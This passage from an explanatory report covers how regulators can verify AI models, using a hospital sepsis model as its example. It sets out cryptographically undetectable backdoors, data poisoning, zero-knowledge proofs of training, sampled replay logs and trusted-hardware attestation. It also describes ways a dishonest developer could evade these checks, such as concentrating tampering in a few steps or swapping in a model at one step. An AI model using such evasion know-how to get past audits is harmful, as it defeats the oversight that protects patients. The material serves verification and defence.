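4. It repeats this for 5 or 10 steps, computes s²/L for each, and takes the standard deviation of the logarithms.

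If the ratios are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the result is under 0.1, which suggests a wide valley. If they are 1, 20, 0.5, 8 and 0.1, the result is about 2.

Tan and colleagues prove two things about this procedure. Near a minimum that is stable under SAM, the expected value of s² stays below a constant multiple of the initial loss, and if it grows exponentially, the minimum is unstable. They also prove that small batches reveal conflicts between records that the full dataset hides. When the pulls of individual records mostly cancel out, the mean of s² over random batches of size B exceeds the full-dataset value by roughly

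ρ² × (average squared pull of one record) / B

so smaller batches show the conflict more clearly. The stability results assume a smooth loss, limited noise between batches, and a model close enough to a perfect fit that a linear approximation holds. Neither result proves that a stable model does well on new data. The evidence for that is experimental.

In a comparison of 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the generalisation gap at its best setting, while older sharpness measures reached 0.58 to 0.64. Tan and colleagues also built pairs of models that had the same visible accuracy, although one model in each pair was faulty. In one pair, both models scored 90% on a test set of 100 images, but on the full test set the sound model scored 88% and the faulty one 75%. The sound model's directional sharpness was 29% of the faulty one's. Across the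 five main comparisons, which included mislabelled training data and hidden triggers, this ratio ranged from 6% to 29%, compared with 56% to 99% for an older measure. In two tests on small language models, the ratio for directional sharpness was 5% and 8%.

To get a certificate, the developer would prove in zero knowledge that a value computed from the model and training data it committed to is below a threshold. Tan and colleagues estimate that this proof would take 89 minutes for VGG-11, an image network, while proving its whole training would take more than 13 years. They extrapolated both figures from another system's published timings.

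The biggest limit is in the threat model, where Tan and colleagues assume that the training data are authentic and that the developer cannot craft or replace them. In the attack by Luck and colleagues, the developer can do this, so directional sharpness does not defend against it. Signatures from the five hospitals on their own records could justify the assumption. But calculating directional sharpness requires the model and the training data in one place, and in federated learning the company never holds the data, so each hospital would have to do part of the calculation.

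An auditor also has to use judgement to set the threshold, based on models of known quality on a similar task, and measuring their quality requires good test data. None of the experiments used medical records or tested a model trained specifically to score well on directional sharpness. For now, the measure looks more useful as a warning sign alongside a fresh test than as a replacement for one.

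### What fresh cases cannot settle

Even with a perfect supply of fresh cases, a regulator learns little about rare failures. Suppose the model makes no dangerous error in 3,000 independent random tests. A model with a true failure rate p would pass all of them with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.001, so the regulator can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 cases. If hospitals run it on 200,000 blood tests a year, that still allows up to about 200 dangerous errors a year. For n tests without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million such tests.

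The bound is much weaker for small groups. If newborns make up 1% of the 3,000 tests, only 30 tests concern them. No failures in 30 tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

A certificate also holds only for the population the auditor drew the cases from. Suppose the sepsis model catches 94% of cases in patients under 75 and 84% in older patients. In hospitals where a fifth of sepsis patients are in the older group, it catches 92% overall. At a new hospital where half are in the older group, it catches only 89%, which is below the certified 90%. The model is the same and the audit was correct, but the mix of patients has changed. Tan and colleagues list such changes among the things that test accuracy can miss.

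If a certificate identified its population and gave results by age group, the new hospital could redo this sum for its own patients, provided the rates within each group were the same there. They may not be if the hospital's laboratory measures lactate differently, or if its doctors order blood tests later in the illness. It is safer for the hospital to test the model on its own patients before relying on it, which means paying for new cases again.

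Random testing is weakest against behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose, such as a backdoor, which a trainer plants in a model and only special inputs set off. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier has a backdoored version that behaves the same on every input an outsider can feasibly find, so efficient testing cannot detect the backdoor. Someone with the secret key can change the model's answer by slightly altering any input. For two families of simple models, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The proof for one family assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes that a tightly connected group planted in a random network is hard to find.

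The theorem is consistent with a certificate of accuracy. Inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never occur by chance, so the model is as accurate as the audit found. But the regulator cannot certify by testing that nobody holds a backdoor key.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-access result from networks with one hidden layer to a class of deep networks. In these networks, even unlimited computing power does not reliably reveal the backdoor.

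Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The user avoids asking the model about the suspicious input directly. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and an attacker may have tampered with the answer for 7. The user picks a random number, say 12, asks the model about 19 and 12, and subtracts the answers to get 57 − 36 = 21. Repeating this with other random numbers guards against an occasional wrong answer. The method is proven to work only where the true answers lie close to certain simple functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. An auditor would first have to show that sepsis risk is close to such a function.

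*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on one way of planting backdoors. If the secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters the model only through the labels of its training examples, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The constructions from 2022 insert the rule in other ways, so this limit does not apply to them. Kaneko's defender also needs the weights and a supply of known triggers, which a regulator who sees only commitments and proofs does not have.

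Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest checking the training itself. The developer would prove that it followed a standard procedure and used random numbers it did not choose. They expect this to work when a client hires the developer only for its computing power, and to be much harder when the developer also designs the training.

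## Can a developer prove which data and procedure produced the model?

A good test score doesn't show that nobody planted a backdoor during training, or whose records the model learned from. For that, the regulator needs evidence about the training itself. The company that sells the sepsis model might make three claims about its data:

- It trained the model on the five hospitals' records.
- It used no other records.
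- It did not use the record of one particular patient, who had refused consent.

The claim about the hospitals' records is the easiest to support, because a model tends to do slightly better on records it was trained on, and a statistical test can often detect this across thousands of records. It is much harder to show that the company used nothing else. A few hundred extra records among a million may barely change the model's answers, and the regulator doesn't know which records to look for. The regulator does know which record belongs to the patient who refused consent, but finding no trace of it proves little, since a model can train on a record without memorising it. Liu and Sharma note in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that statistical methods can usually show only that a developer used some data, not that it left some out.

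An auditor can check both negative claims with evidence for every training step. If the company commits to a list of records and shows that every step used only records from that list, then no other records were used. To show that the patient's record is not on the list, the company can sort the list by hash before committing to it. If the hash of her record begins with 5c2, and the company proves that two neighbouring entries begin with 5c0 and 5c7, her record cannot be on the list. This rules out only an exact copy, because the same blood test with a different time stamp has a completely different hash.

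Data can also get in through a network that somebody else trained, because a model that starts from that network inherits what it learned. A training program could also have a dataset written into its code. Liu and Sharma therefore give the auditor the starting weights and limit the size of the program. No proof of this kind can show whether the records on the list are genuine, so one would not have stopped the attack by Luck and colleagues.

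### Why not train the model again?

The obvious check is for an auditor to repeat the training and compare the results. This doubles the computing cost, which is affordable for a small medical model but not for a language model that cost $100 million to train. It also requires the auditor to see the confidential records.

If an auditor repeated the training with the same data and procedure, the auditor's model would probably still differ from the developer's. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and may combine the parts in a different order on each run. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over thousands of steps. An auditor who ends up with slightly different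 weights can't tell whether the cause was rounding or a hundred extra training records.

A developer can make reruns match by forcing its GPUs to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this adds 1.6 to 8.2% to the running time of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. The slowdown is worse when several GPUs share the work of a single layer, because the settings that fix the order reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%. The method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) also makes reruns match, but it needs a third party whom the developer trusts with the data.

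In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a check that takes less computation. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor reruns the training for only some of those intervals. Researchers later found ways to forge such records with less work than honest training would take. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) classes the method as requiring little computation but offering a statistical guarantee, not a cryptographic one.

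In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which adds a test of the saved weights. A language model temporarily overfits to whatever it has just trained on, so weights saved right after a batch of data should do unusually well on that batch. If they don't, the developer probably skipped that batch. The test is poor at detecting added data, because training on secret extra data doesn't remove the signs of training on the declared data. Liu and Sharma report low detection rates for such additions. The company's claim that it used no other data for the sepsis model therefore remains largely unchecked.

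### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a developer prove how a model was trained without showing anyone the data or relying on records that could be forged. The developer commits to the dataset and the final weights, then proves that the stated procedure produces those weights from that dataset. Balan and colleagues point out that the procedure stays public, because the auditor needs it to check the proof. A company that considers its training procedure a trade secret may object.

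Neural networks train by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts w × x. Suppose w is 1 and the next record has x = 2 and a correct answer of 3.

- Forward pass: the model predicts 1 × 2 = 2, so the error is 2 − 3 = −1.
- Backward pass: the slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4.
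- Update: with a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, and the prediction improves to 2.8.

The company commits to the old weight and the new one. It then proves that the record belongs to the committed dataset and that these three calculations lead from 1 to 1.4. The next step has to start from the committed 1.4. For a real network, the proof covers millions of weights. It uses sumcheck for the matrix products and tables for the nonlinear functions, as a proof of a test score does.

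A proof of a test score covers only forward passes through the finished model, but a proof of training must also cover a backward pass and an update at every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the company's work therefore grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

Proving how a model was trained can take months. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proves the training of a simplified version of VGG-11 with 10 million parameters. Liang and colleagues give its proving time as about 15 minutes per training step, down from 22 in the first preprint. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. With 16 images per step, that run would cover only about three passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images.

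Checking the proof is easy by comparison. Each new proof covers the latest step and the validity of the previous proof, so the auditor needs to check only the last one. In the preprint, this last proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however long the training ran.

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that proving each training step takes less than a second for an 8-layer network of about the same size, with 64 images per step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take under three hours. The comparison with Kaizen is rough, because the networks differ and Kaizen does extra work to merge its proofs, but much of zkDL's speed comes from how it handles one nonlinear function.

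The function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the backward pass, it lets a gradient through only where the input was positive. zkDL splits each input Z into its absolute value Z′ and a sign bit S, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. If A is the output, G_A the gradient that arrives at the output and G_Z the gradient that passes back to the input, an honest calculation satisfies

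Z = Z′(2S − 1),  A = Z′S,  G_Z = G_A·S

For Z = −3, Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so A and G_Z are both 0. The auditor picks a random number r, and the developer proves all three equations at once:

(Z − Z′(2S − 1)) + r(A − Z′S) + r²(G_Z − G_A·S) = 0

As in sumcheck, a random r would almost certainly expose a false equation.

Once the developer has committed to each ReLU's inputs and outputs, it doesn't have to prove the layers and training steps in order. It can stack similar calculations from many steps and prove them together. Stacking 1,024 matrix products adds only about ten rounds to the sumcheck. The developer still has to process all the numbers, but the GPU can work on them in parallel and the proof stays short.

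### Large models and small ones

For large language models, proofs of training exist only for a light form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small add-ons. For example, a square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million weights, but its rank-8 add-on has only 65,536, split between two thin matrices.

The proofs still take a lot of time and memory. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, which handles models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The developer has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this adds up to 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory per step, and the proof fits on one GPU only because VeriLoRA works through the layers one at a time.

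*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that also covers rules about which data can be used. The proof fails if the developer swaps in a record that the rules don't allow, skips an update or changes a setting. Xia and colleagues report that it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step.

| System | What it trains | Proving time per step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes | 104 days |
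| zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second | Under 3 hours |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA add-ons for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds | 14–29 days |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA add-ons of rank 8 or 16 | 16.8–31.2 seconds | 2–4 days |

Many models in hospitals and banks are much simpler. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that an earlier system took 72 seconds to train a logistic regression model on 262,144 records and prove the result, though the proof was 350 megabytes.

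XGBoost is a popular choice for tables of data such as blood results or loan records. It builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Suppose the trees so far give each of four patients a 50% chance of sepsis, and three of the four actually had it. The next tree puts all four in the same leaf.

XGBoost adds up the errors (prediction minus outcome) to get −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, and adds up p(1 − p) for the four predictions to get 4 × 0.25 = 1. With the usual damping constant of 1, the leaf's correction is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 on the log-odds scale. A learning rate of 0.3 reduces this to 0.15, so each patient's predicted chance rises from 50% to about 54%.

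*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou et al., 2026) presents the first proof of training for XGBoost. The proof starts from the finished trees, because repeating the search for the best trees inside a proof would be slow, since the developer would have to hide which patients go down which branch. The developer proves which leaf each patient ends up in, adds up the errors from the leaves to the root, and proves that each leaf's correction follows from the totals and that no other split would have been better. The developer can do this for all the trees in parallel. Where XGBoost has cut off a branch, ZKBoost adds dummy nodes so that the auditor can't see the shape of the tree.

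Melissaris and colleagues also closed a loophole that may affect other proof systems. These systems calculate with numbers that wrap around, as on a clock with 31 positions, where 17 and 48 are the same number. Dividing 17 by 5 should give 3, remainder 2, but a dishonest developer could divide 48 by 5 instead and claim 9, remainder 3, and the equation would still balance. The developer could use such false results to make a poor split look like the best one. ZKBoost therefore requires proof that the quotient is at most 6, which is 31/5 rounded down.

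| Dataset | Records | Time on a fast local network | Time over a slower connection | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 19 minutes | 32 minutes | 52 GB |
| Credit card default | 30,001 | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 61 GB |

These times are for 100 trees on a single processor thread. The credit dataset has over 50 times as many records as the cancer dataset but took only 17% longer on the local network. The rounded arithmetic that the proof requires changed accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point. ZKBoost handles only yes-or-no outcomes so far and omits some features of the commercial-grade XGBoost software.

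The proof is an interactive exchange between the developer and one auditor, so nobody else can check it afterwards. Anyone relying on a certificate based on it would have to trust the auditor. Producing the proof also requires the training records, which the sepsis company doesn't have.

### Replaying a random sample of steps

For larger models, Liu and Sharma replace the full proof with a signed log and random checks. Their system, Training Witnesses, runs a protected software module next to the training program. It works like this:

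1. Before training, the module records hashes of the starting weights and the training program, and creates a signing key.
2. At each step, it records fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of data and the optimiser state, which consists of running averages that the training procedure carries from one step to the next.
3. The developer's machine carries out the step, and the module records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
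4. The module uses a hash of these records as a lottery draw. In 1% of cases, it replays the step with the declared program and compares the results.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then switches to a new key.

The steps to replay are drawn after the module has recorded the result, so the developer can't limit cheating to steps that won't be replayed. Because each record contains a hash of the one before, changing an old record breaks the chain. The auditor checks the signatures, checks that each step starts where the last one ended, and looks for the final model's fingerprint in the chain. This last check requires the final weights, so a company that wants to keep them from the regulator would need an additional proof.

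The fingerprint of the data lets the auditor search for a particular text. The module turns every run of, say, three tokens into a number. The tokens 4, 7 and 2 could become 4 × 100 + 7 × 10 + 2 = 472. When the next token is 5, the module drops the 4 and appends the 5 to get 725. Real fingerprints use longer runs and take the remainder after division by a large prime.

An auditor can use the certificate to check whether a passage was in the training data without receiving the dataset. This is a risk for medical records, because anyone with the certificate and a copy of a patient's record could also find out whether the model was trained on it. The hospitals would therefore want only the regulator to hold the certificate.

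The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick to compute, since the module needs one before and after every step. It consists of the dot products of each row of weights with a few fixed random directions. For example, if a row is (3, 6, 1.5) and the direction is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), the fingerprint is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Raising the first weight by 1 changes the fingerprint to 5.67. To hide that change, a cheat has to alter another weight, such as by lowering the second by 2. With 41 random directions, a cheat would have to change at least 42 weights in the row to keep the fingerprint the same.

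Liu and Sharma tried to optimise a 100-million-parameter model to change its answers to chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same. The fingerprint check detected every altered model they report.

The system adds little overhead. When training a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, it took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory, including replaying 1% of the steps.

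### How many false steps does a replay catch?

If the module replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step, a developer with k false steps escapes only if the draw misses all of them. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the module replays 1% of training steps, its chance of catching at least one of 300 false steps is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. With only ten false steps, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Raising it back to 95% would require replaying about 26% of all steps, which would add much more computation to training.

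Liu and Sharma detected almost all insertions, deletions and substitutions of data made at the rates that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning a model. But they spread the tampering evenly over the training run, so it affected many steps. A developer who knows the formula would concentrate the tampering in a few steps.

In the extreme case, a developer secretly trains a different model and swaps it in at a single step. The final model may then be entirely the product of undeclared data, but the log contains only one false step, so replaying 1% of the steps detects the swap 1% of the time.

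The guarantee Liu and Sharma prove is also weaker than the formula. A replay compares the weights' fingerprints, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If a false step leaves the optimiser state correct and changes the weights only in combinations that the fingerprints miss, only the randomly chosen weight can expose it. Such a change to 42 weights out of a billion would almost certainly go undetected. This might not matter much, because the undetected changes in the experiments had almost no effect on the model's output.

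The bigger weakness is the module, which runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour or extract its keys. The module hides its keys by scrambling its code, but Liu and Sharma describe some of the protection around it as best-effort. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to produce a false certificate, and it failed. That is weak evidence about what a company's engineers could do in several months with a sale at stake. The formal version of the protocol replaces the module with a cryptographic proof, which removes this assumption but brings back some of the overhead.

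### Checking part of the model at every step

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to sample. Its system, AFTUNE, is for a client that sends its data to a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret. For example, a hospital might let the provider see its notes in order to tune a commercial language model on them.

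AFTUNE divides training into a grid of blocks, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. A block might cover 4 layers for 16 steps. The provider saves only the values that cross block edges, which are those passed between neighbouring layers in different blocks, and the weights and optimiser states at the start and end of each group of steps. During training, the provider sends hashes of these values to the client.

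After training, the client picks some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment in the provider's data centre loads each one, recomputes it from the values at its boundaries and reports whether the results match. Each block starts where the previous one ends, so the checks can be combined. No check needs the whole model in protected memory.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 2,048 examples took 114.9 seconds without AFTUNE and 128.1 seconds with it, an increase of 11%. For Llama-3.1-8B the increase was 18%. Checking one Qwen block took about two minutes in the protected environment, plus up to 40 seconds of preparation.

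The main burden is storage. Those 2,048 examples produced 179 gigabytes of saved values for Qwen3-14B, so 100,000 examples would produce roughly 9 terabytes. Smaller blocks are faster to check but need more storage and slow training more. Running everything inside the protected environment would be far slower. For a small image model, it took 211 seconds instead of 7.

Jin and colleagues apply the same detection formula to blocks instead of steps. If a provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks 10 at random, the client has about a 65% chance of detecting it. To catch a swapped model, the client can instead check one group of layers at every step, because a swap changes all the layers. In a model with 32 layers and four layers per block, the client then checks one block in eight, and detection is almost certain. A provider who changes only a few layers for a few steps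 can still escape detection, so the client should keep its choice secret until the provider has sent all the hashes.

The protected environment runs on a different type of processor from the original training, so AFTUNE has to accept small rounding differences, which grow with block size. Jin and colleagues found these differences small enough for training checks. But when they checked a finished model's answers in low-precision arithmetic, the tolerance was wide enough for an attacker to exploit.

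Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining random sampling with zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, while a device on the network recorded the traffic between machines, so the developer couldn't invent a log of a run that never took place. The auditor would then choose steps at random, and the developer would prove that those steps followed the committed procedure. Unlike the other proofs of training, these would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed.

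For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the changes would raise the cost of training by 2 to 10%, not counting the proofs. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 problems to solve. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that activate only some of their weights for each token, and both are now common in the largest systems.

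## What can trusted hardware attest?

A developer can avoid most of the computational overhead of these proofs by doing the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and having the hardware attest to it, but the auditor then has to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

Recent server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). If the sepsis company ran the regulator's test on such a server, the procedure that Chantasantitam and colleagues describe would go like this:

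1. The server starts a virtual machine from an agreed disk image that contains the test program. Intel's firmware hashes the image, a step known as measuring it.
2. The regulator requests an evaluation and sends a challenge, such as a fresh random number.
3. The virtual machine loads the model and the test cases into protected memory and hashes them there. If it hashed them on the disk, the company could swap them before the test.
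4. It runs the test and hashes the score.
5. The processor puts all the hashes and the challenge into one record and adds a checksum, which it computes with a secret key.
6. A separate protected program checks the checksum and signs the record. The record passes through the company's own software on the way, and the checksum would expose any change.
7. The regulator checks the signature against Intel's keys, then compares each entry with a value it already trusts.

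| Entry in the signed record | What the regulator compares it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the disk image | The hash of the image it approved |
| Hash of Intel's firmware | Intel's reference values |
| Set-up of the graphics chip (GPU), if the test used one | NVIDIA's reference values |
| Challenge | The number it sent, which shows that the record is new |
| Hash of the model | The hash the company published before the audit |
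| Hash of the test cases | Its own hash of the cases |
| Hash of the score | The hash of the score the company reports |

### Configurations and properties

Traditional attestation covers only the machine's configuration, which the first three rows of the table describe. The regulator can work out or look up those values in advance.

A property is a statement about what the software did, such as "this model caught 92% of these cases". The regulator can't compute the hash of a secret model or of a hospital's records. But each hospital could sign a hash of its own records, and the regulator could look for that hash in the record of a training run.

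The signature shows only that a certain program turned certain inputs into a certain output. Somebody still has to read the program and confirm that it measures the right thing. If a test script counted every unanswered case as correct, the hardware would sign the inflated score. Duddu and colleagues similarly note that attestation can confirm that the training code included differential privacy, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly.

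### Laminator and verifiable model cards

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training and test results. Readers normally have to trust the developer that its contents are accurate. Duddu and colleagues presented Laminator in 2024 as the first system for verifiable model cards. It uses trusted hardware to sign the entries.

Each kind of entry in the card is produced by a separate script running inside a TEE. One script reports statistics about a dataset, such as the share of women among patients with sepsis, without revealing the records. Others train the model, measure its accuracy or link an answer to the model that gave it. The auditor's software checks the signatures and assembles the card. It also has a list of the claims each script may make, so a script approved for measuring accuracy can't add a claim about the training data.

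Hashing and signing added 1.2 seconds to the 311 minutes it took to train an image network with 9.2 million parameters. The training already ran inside a TEE, so this comparison leaves out any slowdown from the TEE itself. The prototype also had no GPU, which rules out large language models.

Laminator's prototype uses Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older Intel design that protects single programs instead of virtual machines. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later server chips in favour of TDX, but will support existing machines into the early 2030s. Laminator's design doesn't depend on SGX. However, TDX currently relies on an SGX program to sign its records, so Intel will have to replace that program.

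### PAL*M and large datasets

PAL*M (Chantasantitam et al., January 2026) extends the approach to language models. It combines TDX with an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own protected mode. The GPU signs a statement of its firmware and settings, which becomes part of the final record. It exchanges data with the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.

Large datasets were harder to handle. The Pile, a collection of training text, is over 800 gigabytes, while the prototype's virtual machine had 128 gigabytes of memory. Training software therefore leaves the data on disk and reads records in random order as it needs them. The company controls the disk, so hashing the dataset once at the start would not stop the company from swapping records later.

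PAL*M instead hashes each record as it is read. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every reading order, and the regulator would have nothing to compare it with. PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and three records become 7, 20 and 33:

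- In that order, 7 × 20 = 140, which leaves 39. Then 39 × 33 = 1,287, which leaves 75.
- In another order, 33 × 7 = 231, which leaves 29. Then 29 × 20 = 580, which also leaves 75.

If the company swaps the second record for one that becomes 21, the result is 3. The real prime has 2,048 bits, so finding a swap that leaves the result unchanged is infeasible.

A hash that ignores order lets the company return record 9 when the program requests record 5, and training on records in a chosen order can bias a model. PAL*M therefore hashes each record together with its requested position, so a record from the wrong position changes the result.

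The method works only when the program reads every record exactly once. For operations that use part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets the program check one record at a time. PAL*M can also sign a statement that a multiset hash and an ordinary hash belong to the same dataset, in case a hospital has published only the ordinary hash. This takes 3.65 milliseconds per record, or about an hour for a million records.

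The table shows the overhead of attesting each operation. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When an operation used a dataset, the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Time without attestation | Time with attestation | Attestation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on a dataset of books | 332 min | 577 min | 42.5% |
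| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 min | 13.5 min | 4.8% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% |
| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 15 s | 43 s | 66.4% |
| A chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 11.4% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as under 11% for common operations, though two rows they count as common are slightly above that. As with Laminator, the times without attestation were measured on a machine already running TDX.

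Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the operation. That is trivial when fine-tuning Llama, which takes 311 milliseconds per record, but not when computing statistics, which takes under 4. For single answers, most of the overhead comes from hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights, which takes about as long for one prompt as for 50. The sepsis model and its tables of blood results would fit in memory, where the program can hash them once. For the language models, keeping the data in memory cut the overhead to 0.01% for training and at most 2.5% for testing.

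Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, software that searches every possible exchange of messages for an attack. They let the attacker control the network, the disk and the rest of the server. Tamarin verified that an auditor would never accept a record unless the stated virtual machine had been running and had loaded the stated inputs, and that the protocol does not reveal the secret keys. The check covers the design but not the prototype's Python code, and it assumes that the chips work as Intel and NVIDIA describe.

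### Linking attestations together

Several attestations can form a chain if the output of one is an input to the next. Suppose a sixth hospital buys the sepsis model and tunes it on its own patients, using a TDX server in its own building. With hashes shortened to two characters, the chain could look like this:

| Attestation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Hospital's records (3f) | Cleaned records (a8) |
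| Fine-tuning | Certified model (5c), cleaned records (a8) | Tuned model (91) |
| Evaluation | Tuned model (91), test cases (e4) | Catches 92% of cases |

The regulator can trace the hashes a8 and 91 from one row to the next without seeing the records or the weights. It needs outside evidence only for hashes that don't come from an earlier row. The hospital's signature covers 3f, the old certificate covers 5c, and the regulator chose e4 itself.

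If the company then compresses the tuned model to run on cheaper machines, the weights change and so does the hash, say to 7b. An attestation of the compression would show that model 7b was made from model 91, but not that it still catches 92% of cases. The regulator would need to evaluate the compressed model again.

The commit-then-challenge order still applies, so the company has to publish the hash 91 before the regulator reveals e4.

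The original model is harder to attest because five hospitals trained it on separate machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attestation of distributed training to future work, although they cite VerifiableFL, a system that uses similar hardware for federated learning.

### Running the whole audit inside a TEE

In a test with a zero-knowledge proof, the company sees the patients' records that make up the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a way to keep both the test and the model secret:

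1. A TEE starts from a public disk image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware attests that the public key came from that image.
2. The company and the auditor each check the attestation. The company encrypts its model so that only the TEE can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test program and cases.
3. The TEE decrypts everything, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
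4. It publishes the result on a public log, with a signed record of the hashes of the model and the test.

Users can later ask for evidence that their answers came from the model in the log.

In the sepsis audit, the company would learn the score but not the cases. That makes it safer to reuse the cases, which matters when five hospitals need almost two years to collect enough of them. Releasing only one number also protects the company, since someone could otherwise write a test program that leaks the weights in its results.

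Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran three public benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts each. The prototype had no GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU server. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same type of processor without the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU. The team expects a version with a protected GPU to cost about five times as much as ordinary use. PAL*M's results suggest that the recording itself adds little overhead.

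The model fit into the available memory only with each weight stored in 4 bits. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, 7.5 points below the 58.9% scored by the uncompressed model on the GPU, though the gap partly reflects other differences in the set-up. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and present the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. Given a gap this large, a regulator should probably insist on a test of the model that customers will use. The sepsis model is small enough not to need compression.

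There is little evidence from real audits. Schnabl and colleagues mention that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, used TEEs for evaluation in 2023, but they consider that work neither general nor reproducible.

### Hardware or zero-knowledge proofs?

Attesting training with trusted hardware takes much less time than proving it cryptographically. Laminator trained an image network for ten passes over 11,852 pictures in just over five hours. Kaizen would need about 77 days to prove the same amount of training on a similar network.

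| | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image network with about 10 million parameters | 1.2 seconds added to 311 minutes (Laminator) | About 15 minutes per step (Kaizen) |
| Fine-tuning a language model | Under 4 minutes added to 258 (PAL*M, 8 billion parameters) | 2 to 4 minutes per step (VeriLoRA, 3 to 13 billion parameters) |
| One answer from a language model | 29 seconds added (PAL*M, 8 billion parameters) | 388 seconds (zkLLM, 7 billion parameters) |
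| Version of the model it covers | The one that ran | Usually a copy with rounded weights |
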